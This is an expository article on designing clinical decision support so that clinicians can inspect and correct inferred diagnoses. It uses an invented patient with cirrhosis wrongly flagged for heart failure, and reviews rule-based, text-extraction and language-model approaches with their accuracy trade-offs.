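# Designing clinical decision support whose inferences clinicians can inspect and correct

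## Inferred conditions, and how an editable list differs from a fixed recommendation

Clinical decision support is software that applies medical knowledge to one patient's data and gives a health professional an assessment of that patient or a recommendation about the patient's care. The definition in *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* covers simple reminders as well as complex risk prediction, so it includes both a prompt to book a screening test and a program that proposes diagnoses. Much of this software draws on the electronic health record, where a hospital or practice keeps patients' test results, prescriptions, notes and billing codes.

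An inferred condition is a diagnosis or other patient fact that software has concluded from other data and that no clinician has yet confirmed. Some decision support starts by inferring conditions to fill gaps in patient records. Wright, Schreiber and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, give the example of a patient who takes metformin and has an HbA1c (a blood test that reflects glucose levels over the past few months) of 9.2%. She very probably has diabetes, even if it is not on her list of diagnoses.

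A fixed recommendation displays only the advice that follows from the inferred condition, such as "start this drug", which the clinician can follow or ignore. An editable inference displays the condition itself, with the entries it came from, and lets the clinician confirm, change or reject it. The argument for editable inferences is that clinicians who can see and correct the software's premise will catch mistakes that would otherwise reach the patient. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim and could be wrong. Clinicians might not look at the inference, might agree with it when it is wrong, or might correct it and find that the advice stays the same.

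### Weed's problem list

Diagnoses are usually recorded in the problem list, the part of a health record that lists a patient's current and important past conditions. The physician Lawrence Weed created it in the 1960s as part of his problem-oriented medical record, in which doctors organize their notes around the patient's problems. *Healthcare provider attitudes towards the problem list in an electronic health record* (Holmes, Brown and colleagues, 2012) describes the list's purpose as giving a practitioner a quick sense of the patient, so that nothing important to treatment stays hidden in the notes. In the article that introduced the idea, Weed argued that the list should have high priority for computer storage because "a complete and accurate list of problems should play a central part" in managing patients.

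Weed's problem list was wider than the one most American clinicians now keep. Ceusters and Blaisure compare the two definitions in *Caveats for the Use of the Active Problem List as Ground Truth*. Weed wanted the list to include established diagnoses and every unexplained finding that did not yet point to a specific disease. The American definition covers current and active diagnoses, plus past ones relevant to present care. On Weed's list, a doctor could write "abnormal blood result, cause unknown" and leave it there until somebody found out more. A list limited to diagnoses has no obvious place for that entry, so software that writes to such a list has to enter a diagnosis or leave the finding out.

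A recorded fact is something that a person or an instrument entered, such as a prescription, a potassium result, or the words "atrial fibrillation" on the problem list. An inferred condition is a conclusion about the patient that goes beyond any single entry. A recommendation is a statement of what somebody should do about the patient's condition. Software that displays only a recommendation has often inferred a condition first. That inferred condition is an intermediate conclusion, a step between the record and the recommendation.

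Problems that clinicians record can also be wrong. Ceusters and Blaisure examined the database behind one record system, covering about 550,000 patients, and reconstructed how clinicians had edited the patients' problem lists. Of roughly 299,000 changes to a problem's status, a fifth marked the entry as an error. Other mistakes went uncorrected for a while. For example, one patient's list showed controlled and uncontrolled diabetes as two simultaneous problems. An inferred condition therefore joins a list that already contains human errors, and software that treats the list as fact will rely on those errors too.

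### Why software infers conditions at all

Wright and colleagues report from their earlier work that, in one health network, problem lists included the condition for 4.7% of patients with renal insufficiency or failure, 50.7% of those with hypertension, 61.9% of those with diabetes, and 78.5% of those with breast cancer, the best-recorded condition. Across ten institutions, the share of patients with laboratory evidence of diabetes who had diabetes on the list ranged from 60.2% to 99.4%. The top figure shows that nearly complete lists are possible, at least for a common disease with a clear blood test.

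The lists are incomplete partly for social reasons. In earlier ethnographic work, Wright's group observed and interviewed 63 clinicians and described a "tragedy of the commons", in which many people use a shared resource but nobody has enough reason to maintain it. Clinicians who found the lists incomplete stopped updating them out of frustration, which made the lists worse and led other clinicians to give up as well. Holmes and colleagues add that practitioners disagree about what belongs on the list. They also describe how minor and inactive problems accumulate until the list is hard to use. Software that added every condition it inferred, with no check, would make the lists more complete but also more cluttered.

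Gaps in the problem list do practical damage because other software uses it for screening reminders, quality measures and alerts about drugs that are unsafe in a given disease. Wright and colleagues point out that a patient whose diabetes is missing from the list may not be counted among those who need an eye examination. They also cite a 2005 study by Hartung and colleagues, which found that patients with heart failure were more likely to receive two recommended classes of drug when the condition was on their problem list. That study was observational, and the explanation may be that careful doctors both keep good lists and prescribe well. But if doctors do prescribe because a condition is listed, a false entry will lead to the wrong treatment.

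To fill the gaps, Wright and colleagues wrote algorithms for twelve heart, lung and blood diseases. Each algorithm combined laboratory results, medicines, procedures and the diagnosis codes attached to visits, and picked out patients who probably had the disease but had no matching entry on their list. An alert then suggested the addition during a visit. In the example they reproduce, the patient has a raised B-type natriuretic peptide, a hormone that the heart releases under strain, and no heart failure on his list. The doctor can add heart failure, or can indicate that the patient does not have it, and in that case the alert does not fire again for him. This is an editable inference at its smallest, one condition at a time with two possible answers. (The trial filled many gaps without improving the measured quality of care.)

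Two numbers describe how well such an algorithm performs. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the software identifies. Positive predictive value is the share of the software's inferences that are correct. Suppose that 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have heart failure, and that the software infers heart failure in 90 patients, of whom 72 have it. Its sensitivity is 72 out of 100, or 72%, and its positive predictive value is 72 out of 90, or 80%. Improving one usually worsens the other, since a stricter rule produces fewer false alarms but misses more cases. Wright and colleagues favored positive predictive value, so that clinicians would tolerate the alerts, and accepted lower sensitivity as long as it remained adequate.

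In the made-up clinic, the software now wrongly infers that 18 people have heart failure. A doctor who accepts one of these inferences is showing over-reliance, or automation bias, which means accepting software output that is wrong.

### An invented patient

In this invented example, a patient has cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), which has led to ascites (a build-up of fluid in the abdomen). She takes furosemide, a diuretic, to remove the fluid. She also has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and chronic kidney disease, which together have raised her natriuretic peptide. She does not have heart failure. Letters from a liver clinic describe her cirrhosis, but nobody has added it to her problem list.

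The decision support software at her general practice reads prescriptions and laboratory results. It finds furosemide, which doctors also prescribe for fluid buildup in heart failure, and the raised peptide. It infers heart failure from these, and on the basis of that inference it recommends starting an ACE inhibitor, a drug that blocks production of the hormone angiotensin II. That would be sound advice for many patients with heart failure.

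For her it is not. *Diagnosis and management of ascites, spontaneous bacterial peritonitis, and hepatorenal syndrome* (2023), a review of guidance from the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases, advises doctors in general to avoid ACE inhibitors in patients with ascites, because they affect circulating volume and blood flow through the kidneys. *A guide to diagnosing and managing ascites in cirrhosis* (2021) gives family doctors the same advice. The mechanism is fairly clear. When blood flow to the kidneys falls, as it can in advanced cirrhosis, angiotensin II maintains the pressure the kidneys need to filter, and ACE inhibitors take that support away.

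The clinical evidence is weaker than such firm advice suggests. Tergast, Griemsmann and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of renin–angiotensin inhibitors on renal function and the clinical course*, trace the advice mostly to a single study of six patients. Their own study compared hospital patients with decompensated cirrhosis who took ACE inhibitors or related drugs with similar patients who did not. Within 28 days, 36% of those on the drugs and 42% of the others developed acute kidney injury, which is no meaningful difference, and none of the severe cases occurred in patients on the drugs. But those patients had already been on stable doses for at least two weeks, and people whose kidneys had reacted badly would probably have stopped the drugs before the study began, so the results offer little reassurance about a first prescription.

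However, *Renal Effects of Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme Inhibitors and Angiotensin Receptor Blockers*, a nationwide cohort study, found that among cirrhotic patients with ascites, kidney failure over ten years was more than five times as common in those who took these drugs as in those who took calcium channel blockers. The estimated increase in risk did not reach statistical significance. A liver specialist might still find a reason to prescribe an ACE inhibitor to a patient like this one, but nobody should overlook her liver and start one for heart failure she does not have.

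### The same mistake in both designs

With a fixed recommendation, her doctor opens the record and sees "Consider starting an ACE inhibitor", a button to accept and a button to dismiss. A doctor who has never met her and has eight minutes for the visit may well accept. One who remembers the ascites will dismiss it, which keeps her safe that day. But the software still wrongly infers that she has heart failure, so it can produce a different heart-failure reminder next month, or count her in a quality report as a heart-failure patient without proper treatment. The software's designers also learn very little from the dismissal, because the software records the same thing whether the doctor dismissed the recommendation because of cirrhosis or because she was running late.

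Adding a reason helps somewhat. If the line reads "Consider starting an ACE inhibitor for heart failure", the doctor can see that the recommendation depends on a diagnosis of heart failure, and she can disagree with that diagnosis. But she can only record her disagreement with the same dismiss button, and she cannot tell what led to the diagnosis.

In the editable design, the screen shows "Heart failure: inferred, not confirmed". Beneath it are the furosemide prescription and the peptide result, each attached to the inference by an evidence link, a connection to a record entry that supports or contradicts it. The recommendation appears below and is shown as depending on the diagnosis. The doctor can now see that the inference is mistaken, because the furosemide is for ascites, and atrial fibrillation and poor kidney function account for the peptide result. She rejects heart failure. If the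 software computes its advice from the listed conditions, as a concept bottleneck model does by construction, the ACE inhibitor recommendation disappears, along with everything else that depended on heart failure. If the software produces the list and the advice separately, her correction changes the list but leaves the advice as it was.

She can also add the cirrhosis. That may be the more valuable correction, because the next doctor who considers an ACE inhibitor, perhaps for blood pressure, can then get a warning. A fixed recommendation gives her no occasion to add the diagnosis.

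The editable design can also fail, because its protection depends heavily on which evidence it displays. Both entries displayed for this patient are genuine. A doctor who does not know her may find a diuretic and a raised peptide more convincing than a bare instruction, and accept the diagnosis with greater confidence. The evidence that would change the doctor's mind is in a letter the software did not read. Even the right kind of test can mislead on its own. The difference in albumin between the blood and the abdominal fluid, a common measure, is high in portal hypertension, the raised pressure in the liver's veins that cirrhosis causes, but it can also be high in right-sided heart failure. The 2021 guide for family doctors therefore pairs it with the total protein in the fluid to distinguish cirrhotic from cardiac ascites.

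### What the review costs, and who answers for the result

An editable list requires more reading than the one-line fixed recommendation did, because it has an entry for every inferred condition, each with its evidence. Most of that effort goes into confirming things that are true. With a positive predictive value of 80%, one inference in five is wrong on average, and at 95% it is one in twenty. More accurate software therefore makes the review duller, and a doctor who has just confirmed nineteen correct diagnoses will find it harder to be suspicious of the twentieth. Other items on the screen also compete for the doctor's attention. Wright and colleagues suggest that the many other alerts in the record may have distracted clinicians from the alerts in their study.

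An editable list gives the clinician more control than a fixed recommendation does, but that control is still partial. *Reasons For Physicians Not Adopting Clinical Decision Support Systems* treats control over the output as a trade-off in which the more the system has, the less the user has. A fixed recommendation leaves nearly all of the control with the system. An editable list is harder to classify because the clinician can change the draft, but the software writes it, and it has already suggested an answer to her before she edits it.

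The clinician remains responsible for the decision whether the system gives her a fixed recommendation or an editable list. *Digital solutions for decision support in general practice*, a review of systems for Danish practices, states that the decision ultimately rests with the general practitioner, whatever reminder or alert came before it. With a fixed recommendation, she is responsible for a choice whose premise she may never have seen. An editable list lets her inspect the premise but also requires her to vouch for it. Other clinicians and programs will rely on any diagnosis she confirms.

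Not every clinician will want the job of editing the list. Wright and colleagues mention that doctors may have left alerts unanswered because they didn't think it was their responsibility to add the problem, though this is only one possible reason. In their survey, Holmes and colleagues asked whether specialists should edit the list or only the primary care doctor. Suppose the invented patient sees a dermatologist, who notices an unconfirmed heart failure entry but neither confirms nor rejects it. It is unclear what her silence should mean.

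For some tasks, a fixed recommendation is the better tool. This same patient is also at risk of spontaneous bacterial peritonitis, an infection of the abdominal fluid. A count of more than 250 neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) per cubic millimeter of fluid establishes the diagnosis, and according to the 2023 review, mortality rises 10% for each hour without treatment. The recommendation depends on a single measurement, and the settled response is to take cultures and then give intravenous antibiotics. Here, one line that a doctor can read in two seconds is more useful than a panel of inferences to work through. The choice of antibiotic is less settled, since it depends on local resistance and the patient's history, but the system can tell the doctor to start treatment before she reviews the rest of the list.

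The heart-failure case has the opposite features. Software inferred the diagnosis from indirect evidence, the drug is a long-term one, and waiting a day to check the diagnosis would do little harm. An editable inference makes sense for decisions like this. Many decisions fall between the two cases, and a single product may reasonably use both designs.

### The "Greek Oracle"

The case for giving clinicians more control predates current software. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), Miller and Masarie criticized a kind of program they had worked on themselves. Miller had worked since 1973 on INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program for general internal medicine at the University of Pittsburgh. A physician gave such a program a case, answered its questions, and otherwise let it direct the dialogue and deferred to its conclusions. A year later, in *Knowledge-Based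 Systems in Medicine*, Shortliffe summarized the objection that the oracle model made no use of the physician's skill at observing the patient and gave her too little say in how to apply the program's knowledge to the case.

Consultations with the program were also long, typically taking 60 to 90 minutes according to *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010). The user had to translate the case into a vocabulary of about 5,000 findings, enter them, and watch the program slowly work toward a result. The project's members came to see that few doctors needed this kind of help, because clinicians seldom lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard; they want help with part of it.

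Quick Medical Reference (QMR) kept the knowledge base of INTERNIST-1 but turned it into a set of tools, most of which answered within seconds or a few minutes. The knowledge base held a profile of each disease, with two numbers for every finding. "Evoking strength", from 0 to 5, rated how strongly the finding should suggest the disease, and resembled a positive predictive value. "Frequency", from 1 to 5, rated how often patients with the disease have the finding, and corresponded to sensitivity. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, mild or moderate swelling of both legs has an evoking strength of 1, which means that the disease is a rare or unusual cause of it. A scale like this makes explicit that a finding can be present, and even expected, and still be weak evidence for the diagnosis.

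One QMR tool let the physician propose a diagnosis, which the program then critiqued against the case findings. It returned ranked lists of the findings the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were absent, and the unmentioned findings worth checking next. If the invented patient's doctor had entered "heart failure", the second and third lists would have been the useful ones, because the furosemide and the peptide result would appear only in the first.

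Modern editable inferences owe a good deal to this idea but reverse the roles. QMR critiqued a hypothesis the doctor had already formed, whereas with an inferred condition the doctor has to critique the software's hypothesis after she has seen it. Miller's case for user control does not automatically carry over, because a doctor who starts from the software's hypothesis may skip some of the thinking she would have done to form her own.

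The 1990 paper also stated two system builders' beliefs about why diagnostic programs had failed to win wide acceptance. Its argument concerns what physicians will use, and only indirectly whether they catch errors. Clinicians still ask for something similar. Participants in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* stressed that they wanted to understand the data going into a prediction and how those data had changed over time. QMR itself won only modest acceptance. According to the trade publication HCPLive, several hundred physicians subscribed to it at its peak, and it covered fewer diseases than its competitors.

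## Producing the inferences and choosing how certain they must be

The method software uses to infer a patient's conditions largely determines which mistakes clinicians will see. Early systems applied hand-written rules to coded data or extracted diagnoses from clinicians' notes. Recent ones give much of the patient's record to a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions about a document it receives.

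### Rules over structured data

Structured data are entries in a fixed format, such as prescriptions, laboratory values and billing codes. A rule specifies which combination of these entries is enough to infer a condition. Before the twelve algorithms described earlier, Wright's group developed a broader set of rules covering 17 conditions, from hypertension and diabetes to rare disorders such as myasthenia gravis (Wright, Pang and colleagues, 2011, *A method and knowledge base for automated inference of patient problems*).

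The group first mined past records for drugs and test results that often occurred alongside particular problems. It then chose the conditions, drafted a rule for each and asked a panel of physicians to comment. Next it ran candidate rules on a sample of 100,000 patient records and compared the results with manual chart review, in which a person reads the record to determine which conditions the patient has. The panel picked a final rule for each condition, and the group tested it on a separate sample of 100,000 records.

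That last test guards against rules that fit only the records used to tune them. These rules performed about as well on the second sample as on the first. *Improving completeness of electronic problem lists through clinical decision support* (Wright, Pang and colleagues, 2012), which reports a randomized trial of the rules, gives an average sensitivity of 83.4% and positive predictive value of 91.1% on the first sample, and 83.9% and 91.7% on the second. Performance varied widely between rules, with sensitivity between 62.8% and 100% and positive predictive value between 79.8% and 99.6% for most of them. The group built the rules for its own record system, so a hospital that codes or prescribes differently would need to check them again.

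Some conditions look almost the same in structured data. The group could tell with high certainty that a patient had either asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), but could not reliably tell which, because doctors diagnose and treat the two in similar ways. It therefore wrote one rule for both, and did the same for osteoporosis and osteopenia, for kidney failure and insufficiency, and for three inherited clotting disorders. Editable inferences suit these cases because the software can display "asthma or COPD" and let the doctor choose.

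A simpler approach relies on drugs that doctors prescribe for one main purpose. Poissant, Taylor and colleagues evaluated it in MOXXI, a record system used by 121 general practitioners in Quebec (*Assessing the accuracy of an inter-institutional automated patient-specific health problem list*, 2010). The software linked 241 such drugs to the problems they treat and collected diagnosis codes from insurance claims. Of the problems it inferred from drugs, the doctors confirmed 98% of the entries for hypothyroidism but only 60% of those for open-angle glaucoma. A third source, the reasons doctors selected when they wrote electronic prescriptions, was nearly always right, but these reasons are recorded facts rather than inferences because a doctor had stated them.

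The doctors assessed only 41.7% of the problems that MOXXI displayed, so its accuracy on the rest is unknown. Among the assessed problems that came from claims or single-purpose drugs, they confirmed 73% of those originating with them and 45% of those originating with other doctors. The other doctors' codes may have been less accurate, or general practitioners may have rejected real conditions that they knew little about or did not want on their lists.

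How a rule combines its evidence matters as much as which evidence it uses. A rule that requires both a drug and an abnormal test is strict, while one that accepts either is loose. *The CARPEDIEM Algorithm*, a rule set for identifying heart failure, began with a loose version that counted any patient with a relevant hospital stay, drug treatment or exemption. That version flagged 6.1% of the population, whereas general practitioners had put the prevalence of heart failure at 1.3%. The final version flagged 2.3%. If the practitioners' count was complete, at most about a fifth of the patients flagged by the loose version had heart failure. Practitioners miss cases, so the true share was probably somewhat higher.

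### Extraction from clinical notes

Rules over structured data cannot find the invented patient's cirrhosis, because only the letters from her liver clinic mention it. *Automation of a problem list using natural language processing* (Meystre and Haug, 2005) described a system, designed for heart patients at a hospital in Salt Lake City, that looked for 80 problems in the free text of hospital documents. The 80 problems covered only about 5% of the different diagnoses coded in those patients, but about 64% of the times a diagnosis was coded. A short list can therefore cover most of what doctors see and still omit nearly every rare disease.

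The program divided each document into sections and then sentences, and searched the sentences for the 80 problems. It needed the sections because "diabetes" under "Family history" describes a relative. To recognize section headings, the team had collected 539 different titles from 5,271 documents. A program of this kind also has to detect negation, since "no sign of pneumonia" contains the word "pneumonia". In this early example of an editable inference, a doctor saw each proposed problem with a link to the source document, where the program had highlighted the relevant sentence, and decided whether to add the problem to the official list.

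In an initial evaluation, the program found sections with 100% sensitivity and 100% positive predictive value, and sentences with 89% sensitivity and 94% positive predictive value. These figures measure whether it divided the text correctly, not how often it inferred the right condition.

IBM tried to remove the fixed list of targets. Its Watson system, which had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could propose any problem in a standard vocabulary of several thousand. Devarakonda and Tsou (2015), in *Automated Problem List Generation from Electronic Medical Records in IBM Watson*, explain how it worked:

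1. The program identified every medical term in the record and gave synonyms such as "HTN" and "high blood pressure" the same code. This produced an average of 135 candidate problems per patient, which included over 90% of the true problems but were mostly wrong.
2. It described each candidate by measurable features, such as how often and how recently the notes mentioned it, in which section, and whether the patient took a drug that treats it.
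3. A model trained on 159 records turned the features into a score, and the program kept the candidates above a threshold. On average nine remained.

Medicines were among the most useful features, while laboratory tests added nothing. Hospitals often gave their tests local abbreviations that the program could not match to standard terms. Doctors also order tests to look for a disease, and interpreting the results takes a lot of medical knowledge.

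To measure accuracy, two final-year medical students wrote a problem list for each record, and a physician resolved their disagreements. On 40 records that the model had not seen, Watson had a sensitivity of 70% and a positive predictive value of 67% (called recall and precision in the IBM papers). At those rates, a list of nine problems contains about six real ones and three mistakes, and omits two or three other real problems.

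Physicians who read the same records also miss many problems. In *Physicians Assessment of IBM Watson Generated Problem List*, Devarakonda, Mehta and colleagues (2016) asked six physicians to write their own problem lists for 15 patients and then judge a version of Watson's list that favored sensitivity. Watson's combined scores in the paper work out to a sensitivity of about 84% and a positive predictive value of about 66%. The physicians' own lists had a sensitivity of 67%. In 24 of 27 assessments, Watson's list included at least one problem that the physician had left out and then rated as important.

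This comparison probably makes both Watson and the physicians look more accurate than they were, because a condition they all missed did not count as an error. The physicians still preferred their own lists, which they rated 8.4 out of 10 for usefulness, compared with 7.4 for Watson's and 5.8 for the existing ones.

### Language models reading the record

With a language model, developers convert the record to text, add instructions, and ask for conclusions in a fixed format with the evidence for each. They no longer have to write a rule for each condition or train a separate scoring model. In two recent evaluations, the models received considerably less than the whole record, though people often describe such models as reading all of it.

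In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write one-sentence summaries of patients arriving at an emergency department. The model first selected which notes to read from the patient's last hospital admission, on average about half of those available. Emergency physicians then compared its summaries with the treating doctors' summaries, without knowing which was which. Across 99 visits, they rated the model's summaries 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy and the doctors' 3.40. They preferred the model's summary in 50 cases and the doctor's in 38, and had no preference in the rest.

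The ratings are encouraging, but they apply to whole sentences, so they do not show how often the model inferred a given condition correctly. The treating doctors may also have learned things from the patient that were not in the notes. The raters had only the notes and could have marked these down as unsupported.

Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tested a model on a task closer to decision support. Their system used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to look for problems with the medicines of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside, England. The model received each patient's coded history in date order, with no free-text notes. It listed any issues, gave its evidence and proposed what to do. An experienced clinician judged the output for 277 patients, whom the team had selected to include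 many complex and high-risk cases.

The system was very good at detecting which patients had an issue. It flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found one, a sensitivity of 100%, and did not flag 59 of the 71 patients without one, a specificity of 83.1%. But it identified every issue correctly in only 121 of the 206 patients, and it also proposed a fully appropriate action in only 71 of those 121. Counting the 59 patients it correctly left unflagged, its output was entirely correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), so the output for most patients needed editing despite the 100% sensitivity.

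Another difficulty with language models is that they can give different answers for the same record, whereas a rule gives the same answer each time. When Normand and colleagues ran their system ten times per patient, most patients received meaningfully different assessments from one run to the next. A hospital that validates such a system on a single run therefore measures only one of its possible outputs for each patient.

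The study measured medication issues rather than inferred conditions. Like the emergency department study, it does not report sensitivity and positive predictive value for each condition. A clinic would need those figures to know how often a model is right when it infers heart failure, for example. Newer models may well do better than the two tested here.

### The errors a clinician will meet

A single accuracy figure combines mistakes that a clinician has to look for in different places. The examples in this table are invented.

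| Error | Example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A condition the patient does not have | Heart failure, inferred from furosemide that a doctor prescribed for ascites | The reason for the prescription |
| A missed condition | Cirrhosis that only hospital letters mention | The letters |
| A resolved condition shown as current | Pneumonia from two winters ago, listed as active | A later clear X-ray |
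| The wrong patient or a relative | A mother's breast cancer, listed as the patient's own | The section heading, or the name on the document |
| A wrong date | An old heart attack, presented as the reason for today's visit | The date of the first entry |
| A correct fact misread in context | Hypertension, inferred from a reading taken while the patient was in severe pain | Normal readings at home |

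Resolved conditions on a problem list can irritate clinicians more than their modest danger might suggest. In the 2016 assessment, physicians tended to rate Watson's list lower when it contained more resolved or temporary problems, the strongest correlation for that list (−0.65). Their ratings of the existing lists correlated most strongly with the number of missing problems (−0.77). In MOXXI, doctors had one answer, "not valid", for both a condition that had resolved and one that the patient never had. The two cases should be handled differently, because a past condition may still belong in the patient's history and a false one does not.

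Errors of person and date arise mostly when software reads notes. Golchini and colleagues encountered errors of date while developing their prompts. At first they gave GPT-4o instructions without examples, and it often described events from earlier admissions as part of the current visit. Such an error is easy to overlook because every word in the model's sentence may come from the patient's own record. They then included three similar cases, with physician-written summaries, in each prompt.

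Facts misread in context are harder still, and the NHS evaluation suggests that they are common. Normand and colleagues identified 178 failures in 148 patients. Only 25 of these, or 14%, were errors of fact, such as the claim that a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a heart drug, contained the blood thinner clopidogrel. The other 153, or 86%, were errors of context:

- In 51, the system was overconfident, usually acting on uncertain information when it should have sought more.
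- In 49, it applied a guideline without adjusting for the patient.
- In 30, it misunderstood how British health care works in practice.
- In 23, it chose a sensible goal but an unsafe way of reaching it.

One woman, for example, was prescribed 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, an ACE inhibitor, to make up her intended dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. The system treated the smaller tablet as an accidental duplicate and recommended stopping it. In another case, the system recommended restarting all four heart medicines that an 80-year-old woman with frailty and heart failure had stopped nine months earlier. The clinician considered this inappropriate for someone at her stage of life.

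An evidence link would not have revealed either mistake, because both ramipril prescriptions were real and the doctor would have had to know why the drug was prescribed. Some of these errors probably occurred because the model lacked the missing notes, which might have recorded a patient's goals or a specialist's reasons. The clinician judged that most of the failures would have caused no harm (48.3%) or mild harm (43.5%) if somebody had followed the advice without review, and that one could have caused severe harm.

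### Where to set the threshold

Most of these systems can be made stricter or looser. Suppose a group of practices has 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have unrecorded heart failure, and its software has two settings. The loose setting has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and the strict setting has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.5%.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
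| True suggestions | 400 | 300 |
| Missed patients | 100 | 200 |
| False suggestions (out of 9,500 people without heart failure) | 190 | about 48 |
| Positive predictive value | 68% | 86% |

The loose setting finds 100 more patients and adds about 142 false suggestions, so only 41% of the extra suggestions are true. This figure is a better guide to the decision than the overall 68%, because the practices would get the other 348 suggestions under either setting.

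Whether the extra suggestions are worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The software should display a suggestion when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, where *p* is the probability that the suggestion is true, *B* is the benefit of displaying a true one and *C* is the harm of displaying a false one. This means *p* must exceed *C* / (*B* + *C*). If finding a case is worth four times as much as avoiding a false suggestion, the software should display anything with a probability above 20%. In the example, the loose setting is better if finding one more patient is worth at least 1.4 times as much as avoiding a false suggestion.

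The right threshold depends on how well clinicians catch errors, which a developer has to measure. If doctors reject every false suggestion, the loose setting is clearly better, because untreated heart failure is serious and each of the 190 mistakes takes only seconds to reject. If they accept a third, 63 people acquire a false diagnosis of heart failure, compared with 16 under the strict setting, and other software will act on those diagnoses.

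In building earlier systems, Wright's group favored positive predictive value, while Devarakonda and Tsou thought that not missing a problem might matter more for patient care, even if the list was noisier. They reported that lowering Watson's threshold from 0.85 to 0.70 raised sensitivity from 70% to 80% and reduced positive predictive value from 67% to 53%. For an average patient, that meant roughly one more real problem on the list and three more false ones.

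A strict setting suits software that interrupts the doctor or acts on a condition before anyone has confirmed it. A loose setting makes more sense when suggestions are held for a scheduled review, or when missing the condition could make a common drug dangerous, as with the invented patient's cirrhosis. One product can use both, for example by showing a possible diagnosis at a low threshold but withholding any treatment advice based on it until a doctor confirms the diagnosis.

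Watson's figures also show why designers should not treat a score as a probability. The program kept candidates that scored above 0.85, but only 67% of them were correct. Before displaying a suggestion as "85% likely", a developer would have to check that about 85% of such suggestions are correct. With language models, designers may have only indirect control over how certain an inference must be. When Normand and colleagues raised their model's reasoning effort from medium to high, it found 62% of the issues, up from 57%, but only 62% of the issues it reported were correct, down from 69%. Another model scored these results against the clinician's judgments.

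Positive predictive value also depends on how common the problem is among the patients. If only 100 of the 10,000 patients had unrecorded heart failure, the loose setting would produce 80 true and 198 false suggestions, a positive predictive value of 29%. The NHS system's value was 94.5% in a sample where three-quarters of patients had a medication issue. If only one in ten had an issue, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a value of about 40%. A practice with well-kept problem lists has fewer gaps for the software to find, so a larger share of the tool's suggestions there will be false.

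### Missed conditions on a list that looks complete

A doctor can question a false suggestion because it appears on the screen with its evidence, but when the software misses a condition, she sees nothing to question. If the list already contains twelve well-supported diagnoses, she may reasonably assume that the software has checked the record and stop looking for a thirteenth. The strict setting makes this worse because its suggestions are usually right, so she comes to trust it, even though it makes no suggestion for 200 of the 500 patients with unrecorded heart failure.

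The NHS evaluation offers weak evidence of this effect. The clinician saw the system's output while reviewing each patient, and agreed with it in all 59 cases where it had flagged nothing. But the system flagged something in 37% of the runs when the team reran it on patients it had initially left unflagged. Many of those flags were probably false alarms, but it would be a little surprising if none were real.

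Normand and colleagues suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. They calculated that the system's results would match its own initial results 87.8% of the time, whereas the clinician had agreed with those initial results 95.7% of the time, and they treated the difference as a minimum estimate of anchoring. The calculation is rough because the first run could have been right when later runs were wrong. The clinician also found issues that the system had missed in 28 patients for whom every issue it listed was correct.

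That expert's job was to find errors, and a doctor in an eight-minute visit is less likely to find them. Designers can help the doctor by showing the limits of the search next to its results, with notes such as "hospital letters not included" or "checks for 17 conditions only".

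## Showing an inferred condition so that it can be checked

Letting a clinician edit an inference protects the patient only if she can check it in the time she has. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, argue that most decision support gives doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their own judgment, and adds explanations mainly to justify those conclusions. They list anchoring on a first impression and premature closure (settling on a diagnosis before considering the necessary evidence) as common causes of diagnostic error. Their perspective paper does not test any display, but it suggests that a screen should make reasons against an inference as easy to find as reasons for it.

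### Which conditions to show, and in what order

A threshold keeps improbable conditions off the list, but a patient with a long history may still have more inferred conditions than a doctor will read. Designers can shorten the list by showing on the first screen only the conditions that would change a treatment recommendation or a drug warning. Others, such as a sprained ankle from six years ago, can go behind a "show more" button.

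In 2022, Google previewed one way of ordering such a list in Care Studio, its software for viewing patient records from several sources (Muret, 2022, *Take a look at Conditions, our new feature in Care Studio*). Like Watson, the software finds conditions in clinicians' notes and merges different names for the same one. It ranks them by factors that include the condition itself and how often and how recently it appears. It highlights acute conditions and groups related ones. A doctor who clicks on diabetes may see blood sugar levels, insulin doses, specialists' notes and eye screening results. Google's announcement includes no accuracy figures and no evidence on whether doctors caught mistakes.

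Google's order suits a doctor getting to know a patient, but it is less suited to finding errors, because the conditions that appear most often in notes are usually the ones everybody already knows about. The invented patient's cirrhosis appears only in letters from one clinic, so it could be listed near the bottom.

A better order for checking would start with the inferences that carry the most expected harm, meaning the probability that an inference is wrong multiplied by the harm of accepting it if it is wrong. Suppose the software is 98% likely to be right about a patient's hypothyroidism and 70% likely to be right about her heart failure. Even if both mistakes would do equal harm, heart failure should come first, because the software is fifteen times as likely to be wrong about it. A list that starts with the most certain conditions would use up the doctor's attention on hypothyroidism.

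Grouping conditions can expose errors too. If heart failure and ascites appear side by side, the doctor can see that either one would explain the furosemide. In an alphabetical list, they would be far apart.

### Keeping inferred and confirmed conditions apart

An inferred condition needs a label that clearly distinguishes it from a diagnosis. The label should use words, such as "inferred, not confirmed", because colors and icons can disappear when somebody prints the page or copies the list into a referral letter. It should also stay with the condition wherever it appears, because a cardiologist who sees only "heart failure" in a letter will assume that a doctor diagnosed it.

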